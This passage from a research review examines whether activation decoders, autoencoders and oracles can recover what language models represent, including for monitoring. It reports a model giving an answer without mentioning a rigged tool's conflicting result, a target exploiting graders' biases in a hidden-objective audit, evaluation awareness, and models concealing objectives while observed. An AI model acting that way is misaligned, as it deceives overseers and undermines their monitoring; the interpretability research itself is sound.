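There are at least two possible explanations. The first is that reconstruction depends mostly on a few true details. Claude's false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word seems to matter most. Descriptions from the Gemma-3-12B autoencoder usually have three paragraphs, the last about the final token. In *Some observations about NLA explanations*, removing that paragraph hurt reconstruction far more than removing the other two together. When the robustness study trained an autoencoder on final paragraphs alone, it reached 0.67.

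The second explanation is that false claims can work as a code. Suppose the verbalizer describes every text about dogs as a recipe and every recipe as a text about dogs. The reconstructor can learn to turn "recipe" into an activation for dogs, and the score stays the same. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule out such a swap. A description can also identify the right activation without being true. In 96% of cases, Chalnev's reconstructor could identify which of 1,000 activations a description came from, even though the descriptions contained errors like the one about Sarah and her marbles.

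The robustness study used one small and fairly old model, and 20,000 training documents instead of the 100,000 in Anthropic's setup. Larger models do better. The descriptions for Opus 4.6 were much more truthful than the ordinary autoencoder's (7.6%), although they explained less of the variance (0.61), which is further evidence that reconstruction scores are a poor guide to truth. However, Lek and colleagues' results for models with 27 and 70 billion parameters suggest that size alone doesn't solve the problem.

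### Sorting true claims from false ones

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirming important findings by other means. When they compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

Where a claim appears can also help identify an attitude. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to do a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of which internal features influenced the answer supported part of this account by indicating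 that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool.

Recurrence is less useful for details. A theme is relevant at every token of a passage, but the link between Greg and his job may be readable at only one or two. A reader who ignored everything that appeared only once might discard the propositions a monitor needs. The researchers also tested the rule only on claims about the text, so it may not work as well for claims about the model's thoughts.

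The reconstructor can also be used to check individual claims in a description. If deleting a claim makes the rebuilt activation much worse, the claim was probably carrying information. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims reliably.

Another approach is to train for accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model compare descriptions with the text and its likely continuations, and rewarded descriptions that were specific and correct. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vaguer. For example, when a text announced a university's Korean-language event, the ordinary autoencoder wrongly placed it at Berkeley and then at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained with the reward described an academic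 event, probably at a university, and named no place. Using the reward only in a short final stage substantially improved accuracy with much less vagueness. But the reward can't improve claims about hidden thoughts, because they can't be checked against the text.

Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. An ordinary reconstructor makes a single best guess, so a description earns no reward for ruling out possibilities unless it changes that guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The best guess is the average, which is zero. Learning that the activation is horizontal leaves only left and right, which also average to zero. But if the reconstructor also has a noisy copy that lies between up and right, "horizontal" indicates that the activation points right.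 Compared with their own ordinary autoencoders, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, with similar usefulness overall.

The compute required is another obstacle to listing everything a model represents. Each description of a Claude activation takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped reveal when Qwen3-8B had made up a fact, because the signs of invention were present throughout the passage, but it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at the first token of the reply. Averaging might also blur the links between names and jobs, since each token's links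 would mix with those of its neighbours, but none of their tests measured this.

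## Whether the decoded sentence is the model's content

Suppose a decoder receives activations from "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and writes "Greg is a nurse." The activations may have linked Greg with nursing. Or they may have contained only the words and their order, from which the decoder inferred the link as it would from any English text. The decoded sentence is true of the text either way, but in the second case the link came from the decoder. A linear probe has little ability to make such links, while a language model has a great deal. The most expressive decoders therefore produce the output that is hardest to attribute to the network being examined.

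### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In their main example, a probe uses activations from ELMo, an older language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

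They also tested probes that find the word on which each word grammatically depends. In the control task for these probes, each word in the vocabulary points to the same one of three targets in every sentence: itself, the first word or the last word.

| Probe | Task | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | parts of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | parts of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
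| Neural network, 10 hidden units | parts of speech | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Bilinear | dependence | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | dependence | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The large network barely beats the linear probe on real parts of speech but memorises randomly assigned ones far better, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

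*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word such as "love" the same label everywhere, when it can be a noun or a verb. It argues that this rewards memorisation and makes the task unlike language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule then scores worse, even if it is accurate. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a language model as the probe and got 74.48% on random labels, which would make it look unselective, although the study's other tests suggested otherwise.

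A more basic problem for decoding propositions is that a control task detects memorisation, but a strong decoder may instead have a general skill at reading text. Suppose the activations contain a text's words in order but don't encode who has which job. A decoder that can read English will still answer correctly, even for names absent from its training. On a control task that gives each name a random job regardless of the text, it will fail on new names. Its high real accuracy and low control accuracy make it look selective, even though it matched the names to the jobs itself.

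A control works better when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying early activations succeeds more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B on the ranking measure described earlier for truth probes. When the decoder is a language model, the control should rule out that it is only recovering the text.

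### Text inversion

An oracle that relies on text inversion reconstructs the input and answers from that reconstruction. This may have happened in an example from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, by Jakkli and colleagues. A model checks that 17 × 23 = 391, then writes "Wait," and changes course. The oracle receives only the activations at ". Wait," and has to explain the change. When the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to check the last digit instead of using an algebraic identity, the oracle's explanation changed to match. But the words "units digit" came immediately before the full stop, so the oracle could have recovered that phrase and built a plausible reason around it. The researchers edited 15 pieces of reasoning in this way, and whenever the oracle updated its explanation correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it received.

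Inversion matters for propositions because a network can store the parts of an answer without combining them. In the stories about Bob and Carla, Llama seemed to store the cup, the coffee and the fact that Bob was watching separately until a question required them. An oracle that recovered these parts could combine them itself and report Bob's belief before Llama had represented it.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses inversion explicitly. One model reconstructs a text from the activation, and a separate model answers questions using only that text. This doesn't show that the target model composed anything, but anyone can inspect the text and see which step produced the answer.

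### Whether descriptions add anything to the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether decoders report anything that is available only from a model's internal states. They used six kinds of general knowledge from earlier evaluations, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. A decoder trained on the *LatentQA* data averaged 64% with activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that received the input text and the question but no activations. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model averaged 68% and the decoder 61%.

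They then tested inversion directly. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations, and had ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstructions. This method averaged 64%, compared with 61% for the decoder that read the same layer. So a decoder can score well on these questions without reading anything except the text. This doesn't prove that the decoder works by inversion, since different methods can reach similar scores.

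In a harder test, Li and colleagues gave target models knowledge that the decoder lacked, by training them on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. The targets learned these facts, but both the trained decoder and the untrained *Patchscopes* method scored zero on all six attributes. In another version, the researchers shuffled real attributes among the people. The decoder's answers fitted the original, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

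The opposite mismatch is more troubling. When the decoder had learned the biographies and the target had not, the trained decoder still named the biographies' attributes 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute, even though the target's activations could not have contained those facts. Some of the answers were probably lucky guesses, because the decoder had learned at most ten possible values for each attribute, but even a guess from that list reports something the target doesn't represent.

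More varied training can partly overcome this. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues recovered some biographical facts that the target models had learned in training but that weren't in the input text. Some evidence also suggests that oracles can beat a text-only model. When Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to change course, the original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with the activations of the last 50 tokens, more than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text. The oracle scored 1.26 with only the final activation. A more capable model might have scored higher from the text, though.

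Since an oracle usually starts as a copy of its target, it can be hard to tell whether it is reporting the target's knowledge or its own. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what Qwen was hiding about topics that the Chinese government censors. An ordinary Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well, and the oracle sometimes revealed more without any activations. The oracle's training seems to have weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen. Starting as a copy can also cause an oracle to miss what its target knows. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words. The forum version of the paper reports that an oracle built on a model that was hiding a word very rarely recovered the word.

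### Predicting activations from properties

One way to keep the decoder from doing the composing is to reverse the direction of the probe. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predict activations from properties that the researcher supplies. They call this an encoding probe and measure its error as

unexplained variance = remaining squared error / total squared variation in the activations

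Researchers fit the probe with every property, remove one group of properties, fit it again, and measure how much the unexplained variance rises. Suppose it is 0.40 with every property, 0.55 without word identity and 0.41 without grammar. Word identity then contributes 0.15 beyond the other properties, and grammar only 0.01. An ordinary probe might still decode grammatical categories with high accuracy, because most words nearly always belong to the same category.

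The method also puts different properties on a common scale. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures don't show which property shapes the activations more. Shen and colleagues fitted encoding probes to three versions of wav2vec2 and to the language model BERT, using about 230,000 examples for speech and 180,000 for text. They found that grammar and word identity each contributed independently, while the speaker's effect varied strongly with how the model had been trained.

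An encoding probe would suit the earlier problem of names and jobs. A researcher could predict activations from which name and which job come first, then add the pairing as another property. If the network uses an additive code, adding the pairing won't improve the predictions. If it does improve them on new texts, the activations must depend on the combination, and the probe can't have computed the pairing itself because the researcher supplied it. But the researcher has to think of the pairing first, so an encoding probe can't find propositions that the researcher didn't anticipate. It also doesn't show that the network uses what it encodes.

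### Telling true accounts from false ones

Denamganaï treats natural language autoencoders as players in a communication game. In training, one model describes an activation and another rebuilds the activation from that description. Someone monitoring an AI system plays a different game, because they have to use the description to tell a true account from false ones. Training does not reward descriptions for ruling out false accounts.

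To test this second game, a language model wrote short, true accounts of 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. It then changed one or two claims in each account to make up to eight false rivals, for example by replacing "reality-shifting" with "time-traveling". A monitor had to rank the true account above the rivals. Some line-ups give the answer away without any evidence, so Denamganaï also ran each monitor with evidence from the wrong conversation and calculated

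gain = (score with the right evidence − score with the wrong evidence) / (1 − score with the wrong evidence)

With scores of 0.70 and 0.60, for instance, the gain is 0.10/0.40, or 25%.

When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, monitors using the autoencoder gained 58–74% for Qwen. When the alternatives were close rivals, a language model that read the descriptions gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, whereas the same monitor gained 92–100% when it read the conversations themselves. Output from an activation oracle gave a gain of 19%, although the oracle was only given the request "Describe this text." and might have done better with a specific question.

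The monitor also had to judge whether the model gave its answer to a multiple-choice question because of a hint in the prompt, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

These results suggest that much of the detail that separates a true proposition from a false one is lost between the activation and the description. But the test leaves out reversed roles. To make sure that rivals were false, Denamganaï required them to include words absent from the conversation, which rules out "Mary loves John" as a rival to "John loves Mary".

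### Making the activations disagree with the text

A more decisive test would use Feng and Steinhardt's label exchange to change what the activations represent without changing the words. If a model reads that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, and a researcher then exchanges the labels of the two jobs in its activations, the model should answer that Greg is a physicist. The researcher could give the edited activations to a decoder and ask for Greg's job.

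| Labels exchanged | Model's own answer | Decoder that relies on the original text | Decoder that reads the binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nurse | nurse | nurse |
| Jobs | physicist | nurse | physicist |
| Names and jobs | nurse | nurse | nurse |

The second row distinguishes the two kinds of decoder. The third is a check that the edits haven't just damaged the activations. A decoder might still pass by reconstructing a text in which the jobs are swapped, but it would then be using the same signal as the model, which is what the test is meant to show.

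Existing experiments come close to this design. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a direction for being under evaluation to Claude Opus 4.6's activations, and also tried subtracting it. On all six evaluations they tried, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often when they added the direction and less often when they subtracted it, even on two knowledge tests where the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The oracle that detected a faint "pirate" direction passed a similar test. However, both edits changed a single theme and did not change which concepts belong together.

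The oracle did poorly on a natural version of the test. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B maths problems that were either complete or missing a piece of information, and collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to". They then compared activations for the same phrase in the two situations. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing information. The activations may have contained no sign of the difference, and a linear probe on them would have helped to check this.

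### Belief, goal or quotation

Even a correctly composed sentence doesn't reveal the system's attitude to it. A system that represents *the server is offline* may believe it, want to make it true, suppose it to plan for a failure, or just translate it from a manual.

Probes trained on truth labels can at best detect states that resemble belief. Chalmers gives the example of a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. A perfect truth probe would label "the temperature is 70 degrees" false, and would do the same if the thermostat had no goal. To detect the goal, the probe would need examples labelled by goal, not more true and false statements. Researchers mostly have such examples when they gave the system its goal themselves.

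Belief is itself hard to isolate. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, contrast it with acceptance, which means treating a proposition as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A lawyer, for example, may accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained only on true and false statements in one setting can't distinguish belief from acceptance. Researchers could run the probe while varying the stakes and the evidence separately, but they would first have to design suitable data.

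The clearest attempts to decode an attitude concern whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this belief in the descriptions for more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never wrote about being tested. Rewriting prompts to look more like ordinary requests never increased the rate. But signs of the belief also appeared in the descriptions for two of 50 ordinary coding conversations. Both conversations were about designing evaluations, and the system had mistaken their topic for a belief.

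*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) includes the attitude in its question to an activation oracle: "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" It asks with the options in both orders and compares the oracle's scores for the two answers, which reduces the effect of word order. But the word "believe" doesn't guarantee that the oracle's answer reflects a belief, because the answer could be based on anything in the activations that resembles a test.

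Evidence about goals is thinner. The nearest case is the hidden-objective audit described earlier, in which successful auditors learned that the target knew about its graders' biases and was exploiting them. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description also changed which numbers Claude gave, which suggests that the description had captured something the model acts on. Williams, whose work Friedman and Duede discuss, argues that internal features that carry out a task or favour a particular output have some, but not all, of the characteristics of intentions.

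The best evidence here on other people's beliefs is the lookback research on Bob and Carla, in which edits changed the model's answers about what a character believed. That research traced how the model reaches such an answer, but it did not produce a decoder that writes "Bob believes that the cup contains coffee" from activations alone.

### Whether there is one correct log

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract, raises an older objection from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. Several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the evidence about an agent equally well. If so, there is no unique thought log to recover, and any log depends partly on the interpreter's choices.

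Suppose, for example, that a chess program values each move by multiplying its credence that the move will win by the value it places on winning. A credence of 0.8 and a value of 10 give 8, but so do a credence of 0.4 and a value of 20. We can't tell from that one choice whether the program is more confident of winning or places more value on it. Observing more choices would rule out some combinations, but the objection is that more than one may always remain.

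One reply is to use more evidence. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour alone, while David Lewis's starts from all the physical facts about a person. A thought logger can likewise start from all the physical facts about an AI system. If one part of the chess program changes when the position gets worse and another changes when the prize does, editing each part separately could distinguish credence from value. Some of the remaining differences between interpretations may be harmless. "Mine" and "yours", for example, describe an Othello board as completely as "black" and "white" do if one knows whose turn it is. A difference does matter if one log describes a false statement as a lie and another describes it as a mistake. The abstract leaves room for propositional interpretation, but argues that its defenders must either find stricter constraints or give up the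 idea that the best interpretation fixes an agent's attitudes.

Friedman and Duede argue that evidence from a model's internals can't settle the question without behavioural evidence. They discuss a list of marks of desire that includes acting in ways one believes will bring about the desired thing and paying attention to information relevant to it. Researchers can observe such dispositions only by putting a system in different situations. This is a good reason not to infer a desire from a direction in activation space alone, but it is less of an objection to editing activations and then observing what the model does. Behavioural evidence is also limited, since a model that conceals its objective may behave well whenever it is being observed. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend using internal methods alongside behavioural tests in many contexts.

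### Maps instead of sentences

Some representations may not consist of sentence-like propositions at all. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model short descriptions of where things are, for instance with a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. Linear probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly. The researchers then averaged the activations for each relation and looked for a three-dimensional space in which opposites point in opposite directions and combined relations are sums:

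above and left ≈ above + left

At layer 24, in the three dimensions that captured most of the variation, the sums for four combinations like this one differed from the measured directions by 1° to 8°. With a third spatial dimension included, the difference was 4° to 34°. In the full activations, the difference averaged 67° for the first four combinations, so most of what distinguishes these activations lies outside the map-like part. Tehenan and colleagues also report that adding the directions to activations affected the model's predictions. But their evidence is mainly about relations and doesn't establish that the model keeps a map of many objects at once.

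Suppose a model did keep such a map, with the table at (0, 0), the cup at (0, 1) and the book at (−1, 1). The map implies that the book is above the table, though the text never states it. With ten objects and six relations, there are 10 × 9 × 6 = 540 such statements, and 30 coordinates determine which are true. It is unclear which of these statements a thought log should include. If a decoder outputs "The book is above the table", the decoder has composed the sentence, but it follows from what the model represents. A map also has no obvious way to represent that the book is *not* to the left of the cup without placing the book somewhere else.

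Chalmers replies by widening the idea of a propositional attitude. A mouse's map of its surroundings can be accurate or inaccurate even if no part of it resembles a sentence. Chalmers says that taking such a map to be correct is a generalised attitude, and suggests describing the map's content as a spatial structure or as the set of possible worlds that fit it. A log could then record the coordinates together with the attitude, and readers could derive whatever sentences they need.

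Treating content as a set of possible worlds allows for map-like representations, but it also makes the log less informative about reasoning. The book is above the table in every world that fits the map, so the set of worlds can't show whether the model has worked that out or has only stored the positions from which it follows. Editing the activations might help distinguish these cases. If someone changes the table's encoded position and the model's answer about the book changes, the model is probably deriving the relation from the positions. If the answer stays the same, the model may have stored the relation separately.
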